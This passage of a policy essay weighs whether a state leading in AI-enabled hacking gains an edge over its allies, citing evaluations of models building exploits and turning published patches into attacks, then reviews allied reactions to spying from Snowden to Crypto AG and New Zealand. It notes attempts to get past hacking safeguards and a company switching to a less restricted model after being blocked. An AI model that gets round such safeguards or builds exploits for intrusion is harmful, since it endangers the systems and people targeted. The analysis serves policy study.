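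Epoch found the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and searching that much harder will uncover more flaws even with an older model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better methods for steering the models as well as the models themselves. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

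A lead mainly in exploiting flaws is less harmful to allies than a lead in finding them. Partners with ordinary tools could still find many of the same flaws and have them fixed, which limits how much the leader can keep to itself. This protects partners less from being targeted, since a better exploit-builder can get more out of flaws that are already widely known. The curl result may also be too reassuring, because few government systems have been checked nearly as thoroughly.

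### Which model leads now

A model can be seven months ahead of trend and still have a smaller lead over its closest rival. In an AISI comparison reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, and that the older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

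By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer models. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general ability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2, which approved organisations can apply to use, as the same underlying model. This pair is the best candidate for the lead in hacking too, but a general index can't establish that, and OpenAI has been close before.

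Either way, the leading company is American. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports overall cyberattack scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

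### How a company's model becomes a state's lead

Allied ministries can buy the public version of a good American model. The American government therefore gains a lead over its allies only if its agencies get something the allies can't, such as earlier access or a version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic blocks many hacking requests on its public models, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks did not get past those blocks in the company's own tests. An allied agency with an ordinary subscription would therefore get refusals where an approved user gets a working exploit. Such blocks can also obstruct defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model to investigate a breach because safeguards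 had stopped it from using American ones.

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos. This is the most direct public evidence that the model has reached an agency that spies abroad. Allies most need to know what the agency does with it, but that remains unclear. The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, and the engineers could be helping with either. Their presence also does not show whether the agency has a stronger version than other approved customers or has used the model on a real target.

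In an American test, Mythos also found flaws in classified systems, which suggests that its skills extend beyond the public software used in most benchmarks. The test doesn't show that an outsider could have broken in, because such systems usually run on separate networks and the testers presumably gave the model access. Allies still have reason to care, because Five Eyes members connect some of their classified systems and a flaw on the American side may expose British or Australian secrets. The allies may also run similar software. Whether Washington told them about the flaws would be a fair indication of how it intends to treat its allies.

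One advantage a state has over a company is computing power. AISI found that models got further through its simulated networks when they could generate more text, and it expected gains to continue past its limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. A run of that size with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten thousand runs would cost about $850,000. A large agency could easily afford that, although Mythos probably costs more. Chips may be harder to get than money. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States.

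A state may also have *prior access*. On AISI's networks, the attacker starts already inside, but getting in is often a hard part of a real operation. An agency that left hidden software on a ministry's server years ago can start the model from there. Its *target knowledge*, such as which products the ministry runs and who administers them, saves the model much searching and lowers the risk of setting off an alarm. The state also has *legal authority*. A company's staff would commit a crime by breaking into a foreign ministry, while an agency's officers can do it legally under their own country's law. A government can also decide who else gets a model, as Washington did with export controls in June 2026.

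Britain has its own prior access, target knowledge and legal powers, so compared with the United States it would mainly lack computing power and unrestricted models. Smaller allies may lack all of these. Britain has had some access to the models, since AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, but testing a model for safety is very different from running it against targets every day.

### How long a lead lasts

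One way to measure the lead is to find a closed model that an open-weight model has just matched and count the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's index for the same purpose in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) extended the comparison to December.

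| Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Best closed models | 6–10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models on Epoch's hacking index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on three new simulated networks | about 5 months | AISI |

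All four estimates fall within a year, and the three for 2026 fall within seven months. They are less precise than they look because the size of the lead depends on the benchmark. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the developer's own figures for GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, but only 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 percent. The near-tie on CyberGym is weak evidence of equal ability, since Epoch thinks the best models have nearly reached the highest score that benchmark allows.

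The lag also depends partly on what Chinese companies choose to release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model before publishing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so this kind of restraint may not delay the spread of hacking ability much.

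Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, concluded that the argument over restricting Mythos no longer mattered because free models had closed the gap (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). He was responding to a June call to action from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, which he took to mean that they no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands, and he agreed.

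His claim about hacking was premature. The open-weight model causing excitement that week was GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By the autumn, the evidence had shifted in his favor. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in public, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments see an open rival as dangerous, but AISI's December result for a different Chinese model supports the same conclusion.

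Uren's argument is strongest against the idea that restriction can keep a given level of ability secret for long. It is weaker against the idea of a lasting lead, which depends on how much better the newest model is. By the time anyone could download the equivalent of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had released Mythos 5. If every new model renews a short lead, the gap persists, and AISI's trend gives a rough idea of its size. If partners always run models 6.5 months behind the leader's, and the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the leader's model will always manage tasks about 2.6 times as long as theirs (2 to the power 6.5/4.7). If the leader's agency also gets each model three months before the public does, the ratio is about four.

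But the ratio probably overstates what partners lose. Once a free model can take over a poorly defended ministry's network, a better one adds little against that ministry, and Russian or Chinese hackers can use the free one to get in too. The lasting gap matters most against well-defended targets and for completing an intrusion before anyone notices. The gap is also smaller for allies that can buy recent American models than for those that depend on open-weight ones.

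Even a six-month lead can do lasting harm. In that time, the leader could read a government's email throughout a round of trade talks. Any backdoor it installs may remain after its partners' tools catch up, and any flaw it finds can stay usable until someone else discovers it and gets it fixed.

### How patching shrinks a lead

Fixing a security bug closes it to every attacker, including whoever holds the lead. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win "decisively", whereas before, software makers could only hope to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could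 afford them. Intelligence agencies have such budgets, so they would lose the most if Mozilla is right. The meagre result on curl suggests Mozilla may be right about software that gets this much attention.

But attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to build an attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how quickly an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do this with Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before the update reaches users. The researchers gave the model only the information available when each version came out, and asked it to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

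The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the next release, which should make such attacks harder. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including setup, and about the same on Chrome without success.

Closed software is also vulnerable, because a good model can work out what a fix changed by examining the compiled program. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Each of those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

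Faster hacking tools let the leader gain more from every partner that installs security updates slowly, even if the leader never keeps a flaw secret. Updating faster is one of the few defences allies control, since they need neither the leader's permission nor proof that the leader is spying. This is harder for a ministry whose old systems no longer get fixes, and it does not protect against zero-days.

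### What the tests cannot show

AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a lead over allies, because defence ministries watch their important networks, and a spy who gets in but trips an alarm can cause a diplomatic incident. In December AISI used harder networks with better security measures, and neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the hardest one. The Firefox experiment attacked a real browser with its normal protections, but no security team was watching for the theft.

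A skilled user could also do more than the tests show. To compare models fairly, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per short task and gives it only simple supporting software. An agency would have no reason to accept either limit, and it could also combine the model with exploits it already holds and with human hackers who take over where the model gets stuck.

Nobody outside the agencies can measure that combination. The NSA might be much further ahead of its partners than one would guess from the public models, because it already had more money and people than they did before AI. Its lead might also be smaller, if secrecy rules or the company's terms slow its use of new models. Benchmarks could also miss a different kind of advance, such as the unpublished cryptographic discoveries that led American officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption around the start of December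 2026.

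## What allied governments did after spying by allies was revealed

Governments usually learn how far an ally can reach into their communications only when somebody leaks it. The largest leak began in June 2013, when newspapers started publishing files that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. By the autumn, ministers in Germany, France, Brazil and elsewhere had read that the agency was collecting their citizens' data in bulk and listening to some of their leaders. They protested loudly, but what they did afterwards is a better guide to how allies might treat a partner with a lead in AI-enabled hacking. The comparison is loose because most of this spying was interception rather than hacking, with exceptions such as Britain's hacking of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, and because the American advantage came largely from cables and internet companies on American soil.

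### Merkel's phone and the no-spy talks

The first European quarrel was over a claim that the NSA had bugged European Union offices in Washington, New York and Brussels. PBS NewsHour's *Eavesdropping on Friends* covered the reaction in early July. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, told newspapers on 3 July that bugging friends was unacceptable and that the Cold War was over, but acknowledged that foreign services had often helped to prevent terrorist attacks in Germany. She still defended both positions in February 2017, when she testified to the German parliament's inquiry into the NSA. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 131. Sitzung* (2017) records her testimony verbatim.

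Merkel's government wanted a written promise. On 5 August 2013 the heads of Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services and two senior officials went to Washington. According to a memo Merkel received two days later, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, was ready to promise that his agency would respect German law on German soil and that neither side would spy on the other. He wanted the promise to be mutual and left the decision to politicians. On 12 August Ronald Pofalla, who ran Merkel's office, told the public that Washington had offered a "no-spy" agreement. Two days later, Merkel's spokesman announced that there would be one.

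That overstated the American position. DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015) reported, from government papers that German journalists had obtained, that the Obama administration had agreed only to look at the idea. Alexander's offer gave Pofalla some basis for his claim, but a general could not bind the president. Germany was also six weeks from a federal election.

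In October, journalists from *Der Spiegel* gave the government a copy of a document suggesting that American services were monitoring one of Merkel's mobile phones. She telephoned Obama on 23 October, and the next day she said that spying among friends was simply not on. In her office's statement about the call, she asked for a clear contractual basis for what the services did and how they worked together. So she was asking for a firmer relationship with American intelligence on the same day she complained about the spying.

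Merkel later testified that the phone had never been the main issue for her because she had encrypted lines for sensitive subjects. A chancellor would be unlikely to admit discussing secrets on an insecure phone, but someone who suspects a phone is tapped can choose what to say on it. An intruder in the chancellery's computers would find the drafts and files whichever line she used.

According to a New York Times report reposted by the website Artepolítica, Germany wanted Washington to give up all espionage on German soil in the talks that followed, including any listening from the American embassy in Berlin. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, answered that the United States had no such agreement with any country, including the other Five Eyes members. She said that if Germany got one, every other major European ally, Japan and South Korea would want the same. A state with a lead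 in AI-enabled hacking could make the same objection, since a promise to one ally could lead others to ask for the same, and the more allies it has, the more access it would stand to lose.

American and German officials blamed each other for the failure. By the American account, the two sides then negotiated closer intelligence sharing until January 2014, when the Germans ended the talks because they thought an accord without a no-spy clause wasn't worth signing. According to German papers that Merkel read out to the inquiry, Lisa Monaco, an adviser to Obama, said in a telephone call that month that no political agreement was possible in the short term but the intelligence services should keep negotiating. The two accounts are fairly consistent. Washington was offering more intelligence without a no-spy promise, which Berlin needed because it had told voters to expect one.

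Thomas Oppermann, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, had said that failure to reach a surveillance agreement with the United States would be unacceptable and would "change the political character of relations" (Associated Press, 2014). German officials had also said for months that Merkel could not visit Washington until the two governments had restored trust. The talks failed, and she went anyway on 2 May. Russia had annexed Crimea six weeks earlier, and pro-Russian militants in eastern Ukraine were holding a German-led team of military observers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement* (2014) reports that on surveillance she got an American commitment to a "cyber dialogue" about the remaining differences.

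### Why Berlin wanted closer cooperation

Germany had practical reasons to want closer ties with the service that had tapped its chancellor's phone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Germany expels CIA station chief* (2014) quotes a former American official who had worked closely with Berlin as saying that the Germans "get a substantial amount of intelligence from us". Another told The New York Times that Germany made huge use of what the Americans provided from their infrastructure in Europe and around the world.

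Some of the benefit was technical. According to DW's *BND found to have spied on EU, NATO* (2016), German media reported that the NSA had given German services spying software in exchange for data. One would expect such a trade when one partner has better tools and the other is well placed to listen. Germany had also wanted a closer intelligence partnership long before the Snowden leaks. Wccftech's *How CIA read encrypted communications of allies and enemies* quotes a Washington Post account of Cold War cooperation, in which Germany was frustrated at never being admitted to the Five Eyes.

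American officials have an interest in describing allies as dependent, so their remarks alone would not be conclusive, but Merkel agreed with them. In May 2015, a few weeks after a new NSA scandal broke, she told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that she was deeply convinced Germany needed intelligence cooperation with the United States for its citizens' safety.

The American technical advantage explains only part of Germany's response. If Germany had wanted only better intelligence, it would have signed the agreement on closer sharing that the Americans say was on offer. It could turn the agreement down because ordinary intelligence sharing continued without it. The refusal is therefore little evidence of how Germany would have acted if Washington had threatened to cut off the intelligence Germany was already receiving.

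The German example suggests that allies would ask the leader in AI-enabled hacking for its tools and for a promise not to use them on allies. The tools would probably be easier to get, because sharing them brings the leader data and goodwill, while making the promise would cause it to lose access and set a precedent.

### The expulsion of the CIA station chief

Germany took its sharpest step on 10 July 2014, a year after the first leaks, when it asked the CIA's station chief in Berlin to leave the country. It was responding to suspected informants rather than to the electronic surveillance that the leaks had revealed. Early that month, police had arrested an employee of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, on suspicion of selling secrets to the CIA. A week later they searched the home and office of a second man, who had ties to the German military.

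Friendly states very rarely expel each other's intelligence officers. John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer for more than three decades, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he couldn't recall a friendly service ever expelling anyone. The expulsion could also have hurt Germany directly, since the station chief was German services' main contact on subjects from terrorist plots to Iran's nuclear programme.

Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the foreign minister, limited the damage within a day. In the German Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Steinmeier on transatlantic relations* (2014), he called the expulsion an appropriate response to a breach of trust, but said there was "no alternative" to partnership with the United States, given the crises in Ukraine, Iran and the Middle East. In a report carried by Dawn, Hans Kundnani of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that Americans saw the expulsion as symbolic,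 though he expected it to affect relations.

Two less public changes may have mattered more. Former American officials said that the CIA pulled back on certain spying operations in 2013 because it feared the fallout from the leaks. Merkel testified that after the BND case Germany adopted a "360-degree view" in counter-intelligence, watching friendly services as well as hostile ones. Germany could do this without any other country's agreement, and it raises the chance of detecting spying by allies, which restraint depends on in the game worked through earlier.

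The government had a suspect in custody in the case of the BND employee, but in the case of Merkel's phone it had only a document that journalists had copied. Federal prosecutors dropped their investigation of the tapping in June 2015 because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court. Most intrusions would be more like the phone case. A government that finds strange code on a ministry's server and suspects an ally has nobody to arrest and may be unable to prove who sent it, so it has less justification for a step as drastic as an expulsion.

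### The NSA's search terms at Bad Aibling

The Bundestag's inquiry into American spying, which began in 2014, learned as much about the BND as about the Americans. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the BND ran a listening station with help from the NSA. The NSA supplied *selectors*, search terms such as email addresses and phone numbers, and the BND ran them against the traffic it collected and passed on the results. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015) explains that the BND could not fully keep unwanted selectors out of the system. Some of these were for European targets, so Germany had been helping one ally spy on others.

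The inquiry asked to see the list, but the third-party rule required Berlin to get Washington's consent, and Washington refused. The government instead appointed a former judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the rejected selectors and report to the committee, which he did in October 2015. The Federal Constitutional Court later held that the government did not have to hand over the list. The third-party rule, which protects sources, thus kept the German parliament from learning whom a foreign service had been targeting with German equipment.

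Berlin also cut what it sent to the NSA. In May 2015, DW's *BND stops internet monitoring for NSA* (2015) reported that the BND's Bad Aibling station was passing on only faxes and phone calls, not internet traffic. Berlin had reportedly asked the NSA to give a reason for each search term, and the NSA had not done so for internet search terms. Reuters' *German spies revive internet snooping work with US* (2016) cited German newspapers as saying in January 2016 that the joint internet surveillance had resumed, reportedly after the NSA began to supply reasons.

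Germany's cut is the clearest known case in which an ally's spying reduced what a partner shared. It covered one kind of data from one station, lasted about eight months, and appears to have won Germany better terms. It worked because the NSA wanted something that only Germany could provide. According to DW's *Germany, US restart joint spying service* (2016), the station was central to monitoring countries in crisis such as Syria and Afghanistan. An ally with no such station could not have made the same demand, and allies that have one would lose some of this bargaining power if a partner gained a lead in hacking.

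### Germany's own spying on friends

In October 2015 the German government told the Bundestag panel that oversees the intelligence services that the BND had been using its own selectors against EU and NATO states. The panel's *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016) examined a list of about 3,300 targets, with some 15,000 phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers between them. Over two-thirds of the targets were diplomatic missions. The list also included dozens of ministries and a smaller number of heads of state or government, ministers or their staff. It held only targets the BND had already switched off, and the panel called it a small extract, though DW's summary reads as if it covered all the BND's targets.

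In the panel's examples, the BND's spying on allies produced little useful intelligence. The BND had targeted the office of an allied head of state or government because of one telephone call about a kidnapping, and kept the selectors running although they produced no useful reports. It had targeted an allied ministry for years, hoping to learn about arms shipments, and got a handful of reports from a single email address. More than half of the reports from one EU institution were daily news digests. The panel did not find that anyone had weighed the likely intelligence against the political risk in any of these cases. The BND had no written rules on the matter because it regarded this kind of collection as legally low-risk.

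The spying seems to have happened because it was cheap. Adding another phone number to a database cost almost nothing, so nobody had to argue for it. If AI-run intrusion becomes cheap enough, analysts may treat it the same way, and an ally could then have a ministry's files stolen in an operation that no senior official had wanted.

Merkel testified that she had known nothing of this when she rebuked Obama. Christian Flisek, the leading Social Democrat on the inquiry, thought the chancellery's leaders had systematically avoided finding out. Either way, her ignorance supports bin Oslan and Johnson's assumption that executives do not fully control their own spies. In October 2013, days before or after Merkel's famous sentence, officials gave an oral order to stop spying on the embassies and government offices of EU and NATO states. BND staff told the panel that they had begun to worry about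 such targets that spring, before Snowden's disclosures. *Der Spiegel* later reported in *German Intelligence Also Snooped on White House* that the BND had spied on the White House too, although members of the governing parties had often said that it never spied on the United States.

The Bundestag's NSA inquiry ended in June 2017 with a report of more than 1,800 pages. According to Chase (2017), in *Committee on NSA spying presents final report*, the governing parties published it alone after a dispute over a 450-page dissent by the Greens and the Left Party. The Bundestag had already passed a law in October 2016 that limited the BND's spying on EU institutions and member governments to certain purposes, but also gave it explicit powers to tap cables inside Germany. Meister, in *Three years NSA inquiry committee*, saw the law as a massive upgrade of surveillance. The main legal result of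 the German outrage was therefore a law governing Germany's own service, which gave European allies some protection but did not restrain the NSA.

### Brazil's cancelled visit and its fighter jets

Brazil reacted more sharply than any European state. In September 2013 Brazilian television reported that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications and on Petrobras, the state oil company. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington planned for October and condemned the spying at the United Nations. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a nonbinding General Assembly resolution on privacy, which passed without a vote in December.

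Also in December, Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab to build 36 Gripen fighters for $4.5 billion. Reuters' *Saab wins Brazil jet deal after NSA spying sours Boeing bid* (2013) called the award a surprise, since Rousseff had reportedly favoured Boeing's F-18. Many people have since cited Boeing's loss of the contract as a consequence of American spying.

Decent evidence links the NSA leaks to Brazil's decision not to buy Boeing's fighter jets. Several Brazilian officials told Reuters that the leaks had enraged Rousseff and changed her plans, and aides described the choice as partly a deliberate snub (*How NSA spying cost Boeing a multibillion dollar jet contract*, carried by Firstpost). Brazil's former trade envoy blamed a "lack of trust" and thought Boeing would have won a year earlier, according to SLDinfo's *Brazilian Perspectives on the Fighter Decision* (2013).

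But Reuters reported that anger over the spying was not the only reason Brazil chose the Gripen. Brazil's defence minister said the plane offered the best combination of price, low maintenance costs and transfer of technology to Brazilian companies. Brazilian officials said publicly that only financial and technical criteria had counted, and the Inter-American Dialogue's *Brazil & the US* treats the real motive as an open question. The anonymous and public accounts both have an obvious bias, since aides may enjoy describing a snub and ministers had reason to avoid offending Washington further.

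The revelations probably lost Boeing the contract. They gave Brazil no reason to prefer Saab to the other finalist, Dassault of France, but Saab's lower price did. A political preference for Boeing had probably been outweighing the advantages of Saab's Gripen until the leaks removed it. Brazil still depended on the United States after choosing the Gripen, because the jet's American-designed engine needs American export licences.

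Brazil also had less to lose than Germany. It belonged to no intelligence alliance with the United States comparable to NATO or the Five Eyes, and it faced no threat like Russia. That fits the idea, taken from Snyder in an earlier section, that the ally which depends least protests most. Such a country has a similar choice when an ally leads in AI, since it can buy its software or aircraft elsewhere more easily than give up a shared warning system.

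### France and East Asia

France protested only briefly. In October 2013 *Le Monde* reported that the NSA had collected data on some 70 million French phone calls and messages in a month, and the foreign minister summoned the American ambassador. France and Germany announced that each would seek an understanding with Washington by the end of the year. Neither reached one, but in February 2014 President François Hollande still made a state visit to Washington, which Rousseff had refused to do.

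In June 2015, WikiLeaks published documents showing that the NSA had spied on Hollande and his two predecessors. Hollande again summoned the American ambassador and got Obama to repeat his earlier promise to stop. Within a day of the leak, parliament gave final approval to a law that widened French services' surveillance powers. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris that November, Washington made it easier for American forces to share intelligence with France, and the French government welcomed the change. France had little to gain from prolonging the quarrel, because it had strong services of its own and used American surveillance in its war in the Sahel.

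Japan and South Korea said even less, although the first leaks in 2013 had named both as targets. In *Spying on Allies* (2014), an article summarised by the Asan Institute, Leif-Eric Easley noted that reactions in East Asia were less strident than in Europe and Latin America, and pointed to domestic politics and worries about Chinese hacking as reasons. He saw the NSA's conduct more as "trust but verify" than as a breach of trust, and argued that governments should hold the NSA to international standards but press China on them more urgently.

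A second leak a year later allows a fair test of Easley's account. The Diplomat's *NSA Spying on Japan* (2015) describes the papers that WikiLeaks published on 31 July 2015, which listed 35 targets in Japan, including the Cabinet Office switchboard, a line marked "Government VIP Line" and central bank officials. The published reports covered trade talks and climate policy. Tokyo asked for an explanation, Obama expressed regret to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe by telephone, and the matter faded. This happened even though the leak named offices at the centre of government, so the mild response in 2013 can't be put down to vague disclosures.

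Easley's explanation does not rule out a simpler one, that Japan kept quiet because it fears China and relies on American forces for its defence. Snyder's theory would also predict this silence. If Easley is right, Japanese officials were never badly shocked by the spying. But if they kept quiet because Japan depends on the United States, they may have built up resentment in private, and it could surface if Japan came to need the United States less.

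### What Washington conceded

Obama made his main concessions in a speech on 17 January 2014. He said the United States would not monitor the leaders of close friends and allies without a compelling national security purpose. He made no such promise for ministers, advisers or ambassadors, whose messages contain much of what a leader knows. He also left the embassy listening posts in place.

He issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28) the same day. It allowed agencies to use signals intelligence collected in bulk for only six purposes, such as countering terrorism, and required them to protect foreigners' personal information much as they protected that of Americans. These rules were new and came about because of the leaks. The allied governments had been arguing about both people's privacy and governments' secrets, but PPD-28 protected only privacy. Section 3 was the most useful part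 for them because it required officials to review what the agencies collected and weigh its value against the risks, including the damage if the collection became public.

President Biden revoked most of the directive in October 2022. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) kept only section 3, the general provisions of section 6 and a classified annex. An executive order issued the same day replaced the rest with stronger safeguards and gave some foreigners a way to complain, mainly so that companies could keep moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The order lists, as one legitimate purpose of spying, understanding the capabilities and intentions of foreign governments.

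Nine years after Snowden's disclosures, individual foreigners had better protection than before, but allied ministries had about as much as in 2014. The ministries' protection rested on the president's own policy and on an annex they could not read. A later president could drop the promise about leaders without telling anyone, and the promise did not bar agencies from hacking the computers of a leader's staff.

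### Crypto AG and the Danish cables

Two more disclosures came after governments had had years to get used to spying by allies. Miller's *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (2020) draws on a classified CIA history to describe Operation Rubicon, the cipher-machine scheme mentioned earlier. The CIA and the BND secretly owned Crypto AG, the Swiss manufacturer, and had it weaken the machines' encryption. Crypto AG sold to over sixty countries, according to the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon*. The CIA's targets included the NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, which took the Germans aback even though they shared in the profits.

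The operation is a better warning about an AI lead than most of the Snowden cases, because the victims bought the flawed product themselves, from a supplier they trusted to protect their most secret messages. An ally that lets the leading country's AI tools defend its networks would be trusting a supplier in the same way, and would have as little chance of spotting a deliberate flaw.

Few governments acted on the news. Switzerland, a neutral state whose reputation was at stake, ordered an inquiry, as The Guardian (2020) reported. There is no public record of any of the four NATO targets taking a formal step against Washington or Berlin. Much of the spying was decades old by then, the BND had left the operation in the 1990s, and complaining would have drawn attention to the targets' own security failure.

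In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several European partners reported that the NSA had used internet cables in Denmark to spy on politicians in neighbouring countries. Denmark's military intelligence service had given the NSA access under a long-standing partnership. NDTV carried a report that the targets included Merkel, Steinmeier and Peer Steinbrück, then an opposition leader. Danish officials had described the spying in an internal report, code-named Operation Dunhammer, which they presented to the service's leadership in May 2015. It was unclear whether Denmark had authorised the NSA to use the system against its neighbours.

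As at Bad Aibling, the NSA had used a system it shared with one ally to collect intelligence on others, and the host country then had to answer for it. The National's *Media investigation reveals Danish secret service helped US spy on European allies* quotes a Danish member of parliament who said his country had acted as a "willing tool", and a Norwegian party leader who spoke of a serious breach of trust. An ally that hosts equipment for the country leading in AI-enabled hacking, or lets that country's AI agents operate from domestic servers, runs the same risk with its neighbours.

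Merkel and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for an explanation. DW's *Germany, France demand answers on US-Danish spying scandal* (2021) reported that Merkel was "reassured" by Denmark's response. The Danish defence minister had told DR that systematic eavesdropping on close allies was unacceptable. Merkel and Macron met Biden at a NATO summit two weeks later. No station chief had to leave this time, though the allegation concerned the same chancellor and agency as in 2013.

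### What the public record leaves out

The public record of all these cases is incomplete, because journalists can see a cancelled visit or an expelled officer, but governments keep secret what their services exchange. The halt at Bad Aibling became public only because sources told reporters, and other governments may well have made cuts that nobody leaked. Some cuts would not need an order, since an officer who no longer trusts a partner can leave a name out of a report or send the report a week late.

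Public measures can also mislead, because a government can announce a firm step for its voters while its intelligence services keep cooperating. Germany's services, for example, kept sharing faxes and phone calls intercepted at Bad Aibling. It is also impossible to know what Germany would have done in a calmer year. Russia attacked Ukraine and Islamic State rose within a year of the news that Merkel's phone had been tapped, and both made American intelligence more valuable to Berlin.

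The sample is also skewed because it includes only spying that became public. An ally that catches an intruder itself may settle the matter privately and get better terms in return for its silence. "None known" in the table therefore means that no cut has become public.

| Country | Public protest | Formal measure | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Strong and repeated, 2013–2015 | Expulsion of the CIA station chief, parliamentary inquiry, new BND law | Internet data from Bad Aibling to the NSA stopped for about eight months |
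| Brazil | Strong, including at the United Nations | State visit cancelled; fighter contract given to Saab and not Boeing, partly over spying | None known, and less to cut |
| France | Brief, in 2013, 2015 and 2021 | Ambassador summoned twice | None known; closer after the 2015 attacks |
| Japan | Mild | Request for an explanation | None known |
| Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, over Crypto AG | Little | None known | None known |
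| Norway, over the Danish cables | Strong from some politicians | None known | None known |

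## When allies have cut back intelligence sharing

Of the governments that learned from leaks that an ally had spied on them, only Germany is known to have shared less as a result. Allies have also cut sharing for other reasons, and those cases give a better idea of why governments do it. In some, the United States withheld intelligence from a weaker partner to punish or pressure it. In others, a weaker partner withheld intelligence because it feared how Washington would use it.

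### New Zealand after the ship ban

In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government under David Lange, which closed the country's ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so the policy kept all of them out. Early in 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, and Washington cut military and intelligence ties. Cronic's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* uses declassified papers to show that American officials feared Australia and other more valuable allies would copy the ban, and cared little about New Zealand's harbours.

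In February 1985, a State Department official told Lange that Washington would cut back the raw military intelligence it shared with New Zealand, but promised to keep passing on anything important to the country's own security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties*. That October, a presidential directive, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985), kept the cuts in place because Lange had not changed his position on port access.

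New Zealand's records show that the United States still shared some intelligence with New Zealand in 1985–86, although Cronic writes that it ceased all sharing. Schneier's *New Zealand Espionage History* quotes that year's annual report from the GCSB, the country's signals-intelligence agency. The NSA supplied the raw traffic for 171 GCSB reports on Pacific islands and international organisations. Another 238 reports, on Japanese diplomatic cables, used traffic from GCHQ and the NSA.

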